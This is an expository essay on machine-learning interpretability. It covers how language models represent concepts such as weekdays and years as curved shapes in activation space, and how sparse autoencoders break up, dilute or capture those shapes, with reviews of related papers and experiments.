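# Automatically discovered geometry in neural networks and whether it can scale interpretability

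## Activations, directions and curved shapes

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A large language model predicts the next word of a text through billions of multiplications, and the rules they carry out come from training rather than from a programmer. Researchers can read every intermediate number, but it is hard to tell what the numbers mean. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), a set of posts from a company that sells interpretability tools, argues for studying the shapes that these numbers form. In several language models, the representations of the seven days of the week lie on a loop, and those of the years of the twentieth century lie on a curve. If software could find such shapes without a person guessing at them first, large models might become much easier to understand. Goodfire's own staff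 ran most of the central experiments, so it is important to note who ran each one.

### Points in a space of many dimensions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activation that matters most here is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it through a linear map and adds its output to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

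Because every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream linearly, the stream has no privileged axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the read and write matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect the 512th coordinate to mean anything on its own. The rotation preserves distances, shapes and the angles between directions, and researchers try to interpret these.

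### Concepts as directions

The simplest guess is that each concept has its own direction, and that distance along it gives the concept's strength. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early hint came from word embeddings in 2013, where the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that such findings can be fragile. One set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also criticizes the field for not consistently treating the hypothesis as falsifiable. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, but it is hard to see what could refute the weak version, that some concepts are directions.

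Their survey also warns about choosing the wrong variable, which can make a linear code look curved. Researchers trained linear probes (classifiers that read weighted sums of the activation) on a small model that had learned the board game Othello. The probes could tell black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time, which seemed to be evidence against a linear code. When the same researchers probed for "my disc" against "your disc" instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

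There is also a counting problem. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The proposed way out is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are dimensions along directions that are only nearly at right angles. Suppose an activation is $x=\sum_j a_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the unit direction of concept $j$ and $a_j$ its strength. Reading concept $i$ back with a dot product gives

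$$d_i\cdot x = a_i+\sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It stays small if the overlaps are small and few concepts are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but noted that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active concepts needs a width that grows nearly quadratically with the number of active concepts.

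If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from data. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, an SAE with $F$ features computes

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+c_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

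where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts $w_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it counts. (Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the SAE could keep this penalty small by using tiny weights on very long directions.) Other versions drop the penalty and cap the number of features that can be active at once.

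ReLU also makes the weights non-negative, so a feature can add its direction to the sum but never subtract it. Two features can therefore reach only a wedge of the plane they span, and covering a full circle centred on $b$ takes at least three.

### A week on a circle

Weekdays are the usual example of a concept that does not fit on one line. Number them from Monday, $k=0$, to Sunday, $k=6$, and place each at

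$$p(k)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Monday sits at $(1,0)$ and Thursday at about $(-0.90,\,0.43)$. Sunday is next to Monday, whereas on a line numbered 0 to 6 they would be as far apart as possible. "Three days later" is now a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, about 154 degrees:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{6\pi}{7} & -\sin\frac{6\pi}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{6\pi}{7} & \cos\frac{6\pi}{7}\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\,p(k)=p(k+3).$$

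The same matrix works for every starting day. Friday plus three gives $k=7$, a full turn back to Monday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

The circle is a manifold, meaning a set that looks like ordinary flat space when seen from close enough; a short piece of a circle looks like a piece of a line. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is two, because the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane. The difference matters when someone edits an activation to move it from Monday to Thursday. A straight line between the two days cuts through the inside of the circle, and its midpoint is at about $(0.05,\,0.22)$, less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. That region doesn't correspond to any particular day, which is why some researchers who steer models by editing activations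 prefer to follow the fitted shape, in this case the circle, through Tuesday and Wednesday at full radius.

Bending a one-dimensional concept into a curve lets later layers read more from it. A layer reads the residual stream through linear maps, and along a straight line a linear map can only rise or fall. If the weekdays lay in order on a line, its output could peak at Monday or Sunday but never at Wednesday. On the circle, a readout with weights $p(j)$ returns $\cos(2\pi(k-j)/7)$ for day $k$, which is largest at day $j$, so the next layer can single out any day. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) generalises this argument. If later layers are to read any polynomial of degree $p$ off a quantity, the curve for that quantity can wind through $p+2$ dimensions to make this possible. The paper's working hypothesis is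 that networks arrange their representations for this purpose. This fits what the paper reports in Mistral 7B, an open language model, where the weekday curve looks like a circle from above but also waves up and down through a third dimension, so its embedding dimension is at least three.

The circle comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues at MIT found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also tested those two models and Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, on 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31, Llama 3 8B solved 29 and GPT-2 solved 8, although GPT-2 has a clear circle. So a model can have the circle and still be unable to do the arithmetic that the circle seems suited to.

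The real activations may not form a circle, despite how the pictures look. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. They tried phrases like "very early on Monday" and saw the activation shift towards Sunday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), working at Pivotal Research, outside Goodfire, re-examined the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that clock times shift a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", shift it about as much. They also collected tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, and found that the activations formed seven clusters once they removed the displacement that the preceding text gives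 to all seven days alike.

On this evidence, the cyclic order is real, but the analyst drew the arcs between the days. This is consistent with the theory that Modell and colleagues propose, which matches the points of the shape one-to-one with the values of the concept, so seven separate values give seven separate points rather than the loop that a circle of values would give. Seven ordinary features, one per day, could reconstruct these points quite well, but the list of features would omit the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which are discrete, and left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

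### Sums of shapes

An activation for the word "Wednesday" holds more than the day. It may also carry the topic, the language, the tone, the position in the sentence. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a team from Goodfire with several university affiliations, write this as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} g_i(m_i).$$

Here $m_i$ is a point on shape number $i$, the function $g_i$ places that point in activation space, and $S$ is the small set of shapes active for this input. If every shape is a ray, meaning a half-line from the origin, then a single number $a_i\geq 0$ specifies a point on it, $g_i(a_i)=a_i d_i$, and the formula becomes $x=\sum_{i\in S} a_i d_i$. The linear representation hypothesis is therefore the special case in which every shape is a ray. Superposition also extends to shapes in general, which are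 in superposition when their embedding dimensions $k_i$ add up to more than $d$.

Modell and colleagues split each term of the sum into a strength and a position on the shape. In their version, the linear hypothesis is the case where the position never changes. The weekday features that Engels and colleagues examined give this split some support. The direction of greatest variation was usually overall intensity, and the circle appeared in the second and third directions, so the full shape was closer to a cone with the circle as its cross-section.

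The additive model may be too permissive, because any two rays that sometimes fire together span a plane, which could be called a shape. To test for this, Engels and colleagues count a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts (as might happen with latitude and longitude) or into parts that are never active together (as might happen with dog breeds). The weekday circle doesn't split cleanly, because knowing either coordinate reveals a good deal about the other. In practice, reducibility is a matter of degree. The test is also purely statistical, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the shape.

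Bhalla and colleagues chose the additive model because it is concrete enough to prove things about, and they do not claim that real networks obey it. They use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. Whether such structures satisfy the mathematical definition of a manifold is an open problem, and by their own account they use the word partly by convention and partly in the hope that the structures do. "Shape" is often an adequate word and does not imply that the definition is met.

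Some people call a concept "linear" as long as it occupies a flat subspace, so a circle in a plane counts, and Engels and colleagues accept that usage. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* uses the word only when a concept has a single direction and its strength is the distance along that direction. The narrower sense is at issue here.

### The proposal, and what "at scale" could mean

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published on 21 May 2026, proposes that if researchers can surface this geometry automatically, they can begin to understand networks "at scale, on their own terms". "On their own terms" means using the network's own internal geometry instead of a list of concepts that a researcher drew up beforehand. The company's best example is a curve in a language model along which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to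 "wire". Few people would have thought to look for it. Each SAE feature on that curve covers only a fragment of it, so the automatic labels for these features mention words beginning with "Hor", or statistical correlation, but not the rhyme.

The goal of finding these shapes automatically predates Goodfire's proposal. Engels and colleagues described their circles as auto-discovered in 2024, and a forum post, *the future of interpretability is geometric*, had already called for methods that "automatically surface simpler structures". Goodfire added a new pipeline and a much larger ambition. It also cautioned that finding the shapes is "only half the battle", since the shapes are the data structures and someone still has to work out what operations the network performs on them.

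"At scale" can mean several things, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. One meaning is covering more concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and still judged the collection incomplete. Roughly 65% of those features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and capturing rarer concepts required larger SAEs. There is much less evidence about shapes. Engels and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features into 1,000 clusters and could not say why so few made sense as multi-dimensional concepts.

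Scaling can also mean studying more layers or larger models. The 34 million features all come from the middle of the network, and Bhalla and colleagues took their language-model activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, one of its 32 layers. That model has eight billion parameters, while a February 2026 post by Goodfire, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, is about harvesting activations from a model with a trillion. Harvesting activations is a necessary first step, but finding shapes in them takes further work.

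Of the things "scaling" interpretability could mean, reducing the human time spent on each finding probably matters most for understanding networks. A program that lists thousands of candidate shapes saves little time if a person must still look at each one, name it and test whether the network uses it. Goodfire's plan in May 2026 was for specialised research agents (AI systems that run experiments themselves) to study the network's operations. It said these agents were still in development.

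## How sparse autoencoders break a shape into pieces

Most attempts to find shapes automatically start from an SAE, because researchers can train one without first listing the concepts they expect to find. But an SAE builds every activation out of straight directions, so it can reconstruct a curved shape almost perfectly without having a single feature that corresponds to the shape. Instead, several features each cover part of it, and they are scattered among tens of thousands of others.

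Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which SAE features can represent a shape. In capture, the same group of features reconstructs every point, and the number of features in the group is no larger than the shape's embedding dimension. In shattering, each part of the shape has its own feature, and these features rarely fire together. Dilution is in between. Several features fire at each point, the set changes gradually along the shape, and the total number of features is much larger than the embedding dimension.

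### Three ways to cover a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and an SAE with zero bias. Its embedding dimension is two, but it takes at least three features to cover it, because SAE weights can't be negative. Neighbouring directions must be less than 180 degrees apart. Three directions $d_1,d_2,d_3$ at 0, 120 and 240 degrees work if the weights are

$$f_i(x)=\tfrac{2}{3}\,(1+d_i\cdot x).$$

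These weights are never negative, the constant part drops out because the three directions add up to zero, and $\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i=x$ at every point of the circle. Four directions also work, with two opposite directions along each of two axes and $f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i\cdot x)$. Both solutions fit the idea of capture, although they exceed its strict limit of two features. That limit makes sense only if weights can have either sign. In the four-feature solution, opposite features never fire together, which complicates any method that groups features by their firing patterns.

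In an example of shattering, 24 features are spaced 15 degrees apart around the circle, and each fires only within 7.5 degrees of its own direction, so one fires at a time. A point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction gets the weight $\cos\varphi$, which leaves an error of $\sin\varphi$. This is at most 0.13, and the average squared error is about 0.6% of the squared radius. The reconstruction is very good, but each feature describes only one twenty-fourth of the circle, and nothing in it identifies the other 23 features.

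In an example of dilution, 12 features sit 30 degrees apart around a circle, and each fires within 60 degrees on either side of its centre. Four features fire at almost every point. Neighbours share three quarters of their range, and opposite features never fire together. Someone who inspects one feature sees a third of the circle, and its neighbours look like near-duplicates.

For capture, the number of features needed depends on the embedding dimension, whereas shattering needs more features for a longer shape or a finer resolution. The sparsity penalty nevertheless favors using many features. To rebuild a point at distance 1 from the origin using directions of length 1, the weights must add up to at least 1, and they total exactly 1 only if some direction points straight at the point. If an ideal encoder rebuilt each point exactly from its two nearest directions, the average total weight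 would be 1.27 with four features, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. Extra features always lower the penalty, but the reductions soon become tiny.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs lowered their loss slightly by covering the circle with more, narrower features, and could use dozens of them before the loss levelled off.

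### When a small group of features should be enough

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture follows under certain conditions. Suppose a shape lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, and subtract that space's offset from the origin so that the space passes through it. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap $|d_i\cdot d_j|$ between any two different features in the dictionary, all of length 1. The theorem assumes that some set $S^*$ of $k$ features spans the space, that

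$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1},$$

and that the SAE rebuilds every point of the shape with an error of at most $\lambda$. Then, for every point $x$ on the shape,

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S^*} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|=O(\lambda).$$

In words, if the dictionary contains the right $k$ features, no two features overlap much, and the reconstruction is good, then the reconstruction comes almost entirely from those $k$ features. The limit on overlap, called the incoherence condition, is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a torus that needs four dimensions. The theorem assumes that $S^*$ exists, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find those features.

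The limit comes from the way the weights are worked out. Bhalla and colleagues take the directions from a trained SAE but compute the weights with orthogonal matching pursuit, an older algorithm that searches afresh for each activation. It picks the feature with the largest dot product in absolute value, refits the weights of all features picked so far, subtracts the result and repeats. Write $x=\sum_{i\in S^*}c_i d_i$ and let $c_1$ be the largest weight in absolute value. Then

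$$|d_1\cdot x|\ge |c_1|\,\bigl(1-(k-1)\mu\bigr),\qquad |d_j\cdot x|\le k\mu\,|c_1|\quad\text{for } j\notin S^*.$$

A feature from $S^*$ is certain to be chosen if $k\mu<1-(k-1)\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. The remainder after the subtraction still lies in the same space, so the argument applies again at the next step.

A trained SAE does no such search. Its encoder only multiplies the activation by one matrix and applies a simple nonlinearity. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, none of whom are at Goodfire, proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that this makes it less accurate. If there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no encoder of this kind finds the right weights for every possible combination, even where a better algorithm could. The matrix's outputs span a space with no more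 dimensions than the activation space, and the nonlinearity can't turn them into all the combinations. The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is for the combinations a real model uses. But they also found that more elaborate encoders could yield more interpretable features in GPT-2, so the gap probably matters to some extent.

Matching pursuit can also give a feature a negative weight, which matters for the centred circle. Any set of directions in the plane that covers the circle with non-negative weights includes two with an overlap of at least 1/2, so it can't satisfy the theorem's condition, which limits overlap to 1/3.

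If the circle is lifted away from the origin along a third axis, to a height of $\sqrt2$ times its radius, three features at right angles to one another can rebuild every point exactly with non-negative weights. Real weekday activations are closer to this case, since Engels and colleagues found an overall intensity in them as well as a circle. So non-negativity alone doesn't rule out capture in real models, and we have to measure whether it happens.

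### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first measured how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break up shapes by using data they had built themselves, so they knew which shapes it contained. They used eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, scaled all 48 shapes to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these sums. These were TopK SAEs, which set all but the $K$ largest weights for each input to zero, and $K$ ranged from 3 to 25.

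To measure how well features captured a shape, they picked the few whose directions best explained it, set all other weights to zero and calculated the fraction of the shape's variance that the remaining sum reproduced. A shape counts as captured if this score is near 1 with only as many features as the shape has embedding dimensions.

Capture was best when $K$, the number of active features per input, was about four. As $K$ changed, the SAEs passed through all three regimes, and large values led to dilution. Even the best setting was a compromise, because each input contains four shapes with an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing them exactly would take about ten active features. In a language model, nobody knows how many shapes are active at once, so there is no obvious way to choose a suitable $K$.

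The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the embedding dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to about 126, just under the 128 available. By Bhalla and colleagues' definition, these shapes were not quite in superposition, whereas a language model presumably packs far more into its activations.

### The same test in Llama 3.1 8B

For a realistic test, the same team trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five designs: the standard ReLU version with a sparsity penalty, TopK, JumpReLU (in which a weight must pass a threshold before it counts), BatchTopK (which shares the budget of active features across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones). Each SAE had about 33,000 or 66,000 features. The team kept the 16 of 25 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the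 activations.

Bhalla and colleagues then measured how well the SAEs captured known shapes, including those for colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. To get each shape, they ran the model on many prompts that differed only in one value, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and took the activation at the last token. Averaged over shapes and SAE designs, the variance explained kept rising as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the embedding dimension. None of these SAEs had a compact group of features for each shape, a result Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution.

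This is good evidence against capture, but the comparison depends on knowing the embedding dimension, which is harder to determine in Llama than in synthetic data. If real shapes have small ripples in many further dimensions, as the weekday curve in Mistral 7B does in a third, even an ideal SAE would need more features than we would expect from counting only the main dimensions. This could account for some of the extra features, though the way individual features respond also suggests dilution.

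Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten strongest features of each SAE against position on the "years" shape, which looks like a helix. Most features rose and fell smoothly over a limited range, and several overlapped at any given year. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves. In the hippocampus, for example, each place cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and only the population as a whole gives the location. The SAE may be responsible for some of this resemblance, since the sparsity penalty rewards narrow features even on a plain circle.

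Most SAEs learned some year features for the last digit, which fire every ten years rather than over one stretch of time, alongside others for the decade. Tokenization may explain this. Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1997" becomes "199" and "7", and the activation at the last token is an activation for "7". The last-digit features may respond to the digit itself and have little to do with a helix of years.

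### What the labels miss

Interpretability researchers usually interpret an SAE's features through their automatic labels, but under dilution a label can describe a feature correctly without revealing the shape. On the temperature shape, Goodfire found a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat and its effects at the other. A reader who saw both might guess that they belong together, but such a guess is much harder for features on the curve of rhymes with "-ore".

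Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct this curve. Seventeen of the labels involve the letters "or", including words beginning with "Sor-", words beginning with "import-", the word "Corporate" in titles, and names such as Morris and Morocco. The other six are about human evolution, the parties in legal opinions, the boundaries between HTML tags, right triangles, sentences in which scientists introduce an experiment, and names beginning with "Marg". The curve is about sound and also includes "car" and "wire", so the "or" spelling that most people would notice in the full list does not fully describe it. They would also see the full list only if they already knew that the 23 features form a group.

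The six odd labels could mean that the labels are wrong, that those features fire on the curve for some incidental reason, or that they don't belong to it. Reading the labels can't settle which. The example shows convincingly that a list of labels can hide a pattern, but it is one example, and Goodfire chose it. (The post that presents it uses "shatter" for what SAEs do to shapes in general. Goodfire's later post, based on the Llama measurements, calls it dilution.)

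How much the SAE loses also depends on the concept. For the weekdays, which Gupta and colleagues found in separate clusters, it loses only the cyclic order. For temperature or colour, the features put boundaries where the concept has none. Fragmentation also has causes other than curvature. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs for image models split single objects across several features, partly because the training objective treats neighbouring patches of an image as unrelated.

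### How the design of an SAE affects what it finds

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design suits some geometries and not others, which would mean researchers can't simply switch to one design for all curved shapes. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, and came from Harvard, though Lubana and another author, Thomas Fel, later co-wrote Goodfire's work on the same subject.

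Their argument rests on a feature's receptive field, the region of activation space where it fires. A ReLU feature fires wherever $w_i\cdot x+c_i>0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a JumpReLU feature's receptive field has the same form. Such a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. A flat boundary cuts a circle into two arcs, so a ReLU feature trained on a circle can cover only a single arc.

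In a TopK SAE, whether a feature fires depends on how its value compares with the other features' values. Each feature's receptive field is a set of pyramids that meet at a point, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But the SAE uses the same number of features for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same dimension.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on synthetic clusters. In a two-dimensional test, they placed some clusters far from the origin, where a flat cut could isolate them, and others near it, where a flat cut couldn't. They scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature fires on all of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on the outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on the inner one. TopK features had similar, fairly low scores on both.

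In a second test, five clusters in 128 dimensions had intrinsic dimensions from 6 to 126. The TopK SAE's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when $K$ was larger than that cluster's dimension. The other designs adjusted the number of active features to each cluster.

They also built their own design, SpaDE, which stores points instead of directions. It rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of nearby stored points, and it scored a perfect F1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. SpaDE looks like a natural fit for curved shapes because the stored points can sit along the curve. However, their experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another, while an activation in a language model is a sum of several things at once.

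Bhalla and colleagues proved that if an activation is the sum of a point on one shape and a point on another, the stored points have to cover every combination. Seven weekdays and twelve months would then need 84 stored points instead of 19 separate features, and none of the 84 would represent a weekday on its own. SpaDE also explained only about 62% of the variance on Llama. For these reasons, Bhalla and colleagues stayed with directions, despite the dilution.

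### Whether wider SAEs help

Another hope is that dilution matters less as SAEs grow, because a wider dictionary has room for everything. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this hope would fail. They treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ features among the concepts in the data, where concept $i$ appears in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and contributes the loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it receives $n_i$ features. The best division minimises

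$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

An SAE can keep using more features to represent a curved shape, because each one lowers the loss a little. If the shape is common, that small reduction applies to so many inputs that it can outweigh the larger reduction per input from giving a rare concept its first feature. If every concept were a single direction, one feature would be enough for each, and a wider SAE would use its extra features for rarer concepts.

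To make this precise, they assume that frequencies fall as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly and a shape can go on absorbing features for a long time. The number of concepts with at least one feature then grows as

$$D(N)\propto\begin{cases}N & \text{if }\alpha<\beta,\\[2pt] N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if }\beta<\alpha.\end{cases}$$

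With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an SAE ten times as wide would cover only about five times as many concepts. Even one manifold can take up most of an SAE's features. In a simulation with $\alpha=0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, where only the most common concept was a manifold, 100 million features covered 3 million concepts, and almost all the remaining features went to the manifold.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and nobody knows either value. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause concern. For a rough estimate of $\alpha$, they sorted the features of two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 by how often they fire, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and read these as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because by their own formula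 the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the problem disappear.

Their most reassuring result is for shapes whose points vary in distance from the origin, as they would if a concept can be more or less intense. On these shapes, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features once the number of features reached about twice the embedding dimension, which corresponds to the solution with one feature in each direction along every axis. The weekday activations also vary in distance from the origin, so this variation may be typical of real shapes.

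The likely reason is that a ReLU feature that fires over a narrow range of angles does so only at one distance from the origin. Suppose its threshold makes it fire within 20 degrees of its direction at distance 1. At distance 2 it fires within 62 degrees, and at distance 0.9 it never fires. This argument doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, because doubling an activation roughly doubles all the competing values and leaves their order unchanged. Michaud and colleagues ran the experiment only with ReLU and JumpReLU, so it is unclear whether TopK SAEs would stop at the same point.

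They also looked for signs of the problem in real SAEs. If many features crowd onto one low-dimensional shape, their directions should be almost parallel. In SAEs for layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, few features had a near-parallel neighbour. Some of these SAEs contained 10 to 100 features whose overlap with a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one they examined, the neighbour in each pair never fired. A larger share of features had near-parallel neighbours in the older image model Inception-v1, but these might have been duplicates.

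This makes extreme crowding in Gemma unlikely, at least on shapes of low dimension. It is weaker evidence against dilution of the kind found in Llama. Even 12 features spread evenly around a circle, six times its embedding dimension, overlap with their nearest neighbours by only 0.87, so a search for near-parallel pairs would miss them.

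## Grouping features into candidate shapes

To examine a shape that an SAE has spread over many features, researchers first have to work out which features belong together. As evidence, they have used the directions of the features and the inputs on which they fire.

Existing statistical methods for finding curved surfaces in data usually assign each data point to a single surface. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for activations, since one activation can be a sum of points from several shapes. They therefore group features instead of activations.

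### Grouping by direction

In 2024, Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction. They reasoned that the sparsity penalty would lead an SAE to cover a circle with many features, each close in direction to its neighbours. They therefore expected the features for one shape to form a cluster.

They first tried this on toy data with two circles in perpendicular planes, where only one circle was present at a time. Grouping the SAE's features by angle recovered both circles almost exactly. They then divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups with spectral clustering, an algorithm that cuts a network of similarities where the links are weakest.

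Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 features, too many to run that algorithm easily. Instead, they linked each feature to the two others closest to it in direction, dropped every link with an overlap below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups of between 2 and 1,000 features. The weekday group appeared over a fairly wide range of overlap thresholds. Below that range all the features merged into one group, and above it each feature was in its own group.

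For each group, they ran many activations through the SAE, switched off all features outside the group and plotted the partial reconstructions. They inspected roughly 500 GPT-2 groups and 2,000 Mistral groups by eye and found five circles. Three were in GPT-2, for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. The other two were in Mistral, for weekdays and months, and they found nothing else there that was clearly both interesting and irreducible. The Mistral circles had some points between the expected ones, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

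To reduce the inspection by eye, they turned their definition of reducibility into two scores. Both apply to a flat picture of a group, with each reconstruction as a point $f$ in the plane. The separability index is

$$S=\min_{\theta}\, I(a_\theta;b_\theta),$$

where $a_\theta$ and $b_\theta$ are the coordinates of $f$ after a rotation by $\theta$, and $I$ is their mutual information, which is zero if knowing one coordinate reveals nothing about the other. The mixture index is

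$$M=\max_{v,c}\ \Pr\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<0.1\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big),$$

the largest share of the points that fits inside one thin, straight band. If a picture really shows two features that never fire together, the points lie along two lines, and a band along one of the lines contains many of them. An irreducible shape should have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

Engels and colleagues averaged the scores over several pictures of each GPT-2 group and ranked the 1,000 groups by $(1-M)S$. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When the scores were combined differently, months fell to 105th. The scores are useful for shortening the list, but they don't identify the shapes on their own. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups. They also suggested that most shapes might need more than two dimensions, that their clustering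 might be too weak, or that there might not be many such shapes.

### Editing a position on the circle

Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to solve problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the activation at the day's token with

$$x^*=\bar x+W^{\top}A^{+}\bigl(p(k')-AW\bar x\bigr).$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average activation over all prompts, and $W$ projects activations onto the five directions along which they vary most. $A$ is a linear map fitted so that $AWx$ is close to $p(k)$, the position of day $k$ on the circle, and its pseudoinverse $A^{+}$ maps positions on the circle back into the five dimensions. The edit moves the activation to the position of a new day $k'$ and sets everything else to its average. They made 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

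In early layers, the edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five main dimensions. Moving the point to other positions inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

This is good evidence that the two fitted dimensions encode the day of the week, but weaker evidence that the days form a circle. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so a linear map from five dimensions can bring almost any arrangement of them fairly close to a regular heptagon. The twelve months are a harder test because the map has more points to fit.

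They avoided most of this problem by also using the plane that their clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. The weekday activations form a circle when projected onto that plane. They measured the effect of an edit by subtracting the model's raw score for the new answer from its score for the old one, so a negative number means that the new answer scores higher. Edits in the clustering plane averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the map fitted to five dimensions. When they reused both on layer 6 without refitting, the clustering plane gave −2.32 and the fitted map 0.03. So the unsupervised search found a plane that the model uses, and that plane transferred between layers much better than the fitted map did.

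### Features that fire together

Grouping by direction assumes that features for one shape point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from also counting how often features fire together. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), several of the same MIT researchers studied how the two kinds of similarity are related. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as occurring together if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens.

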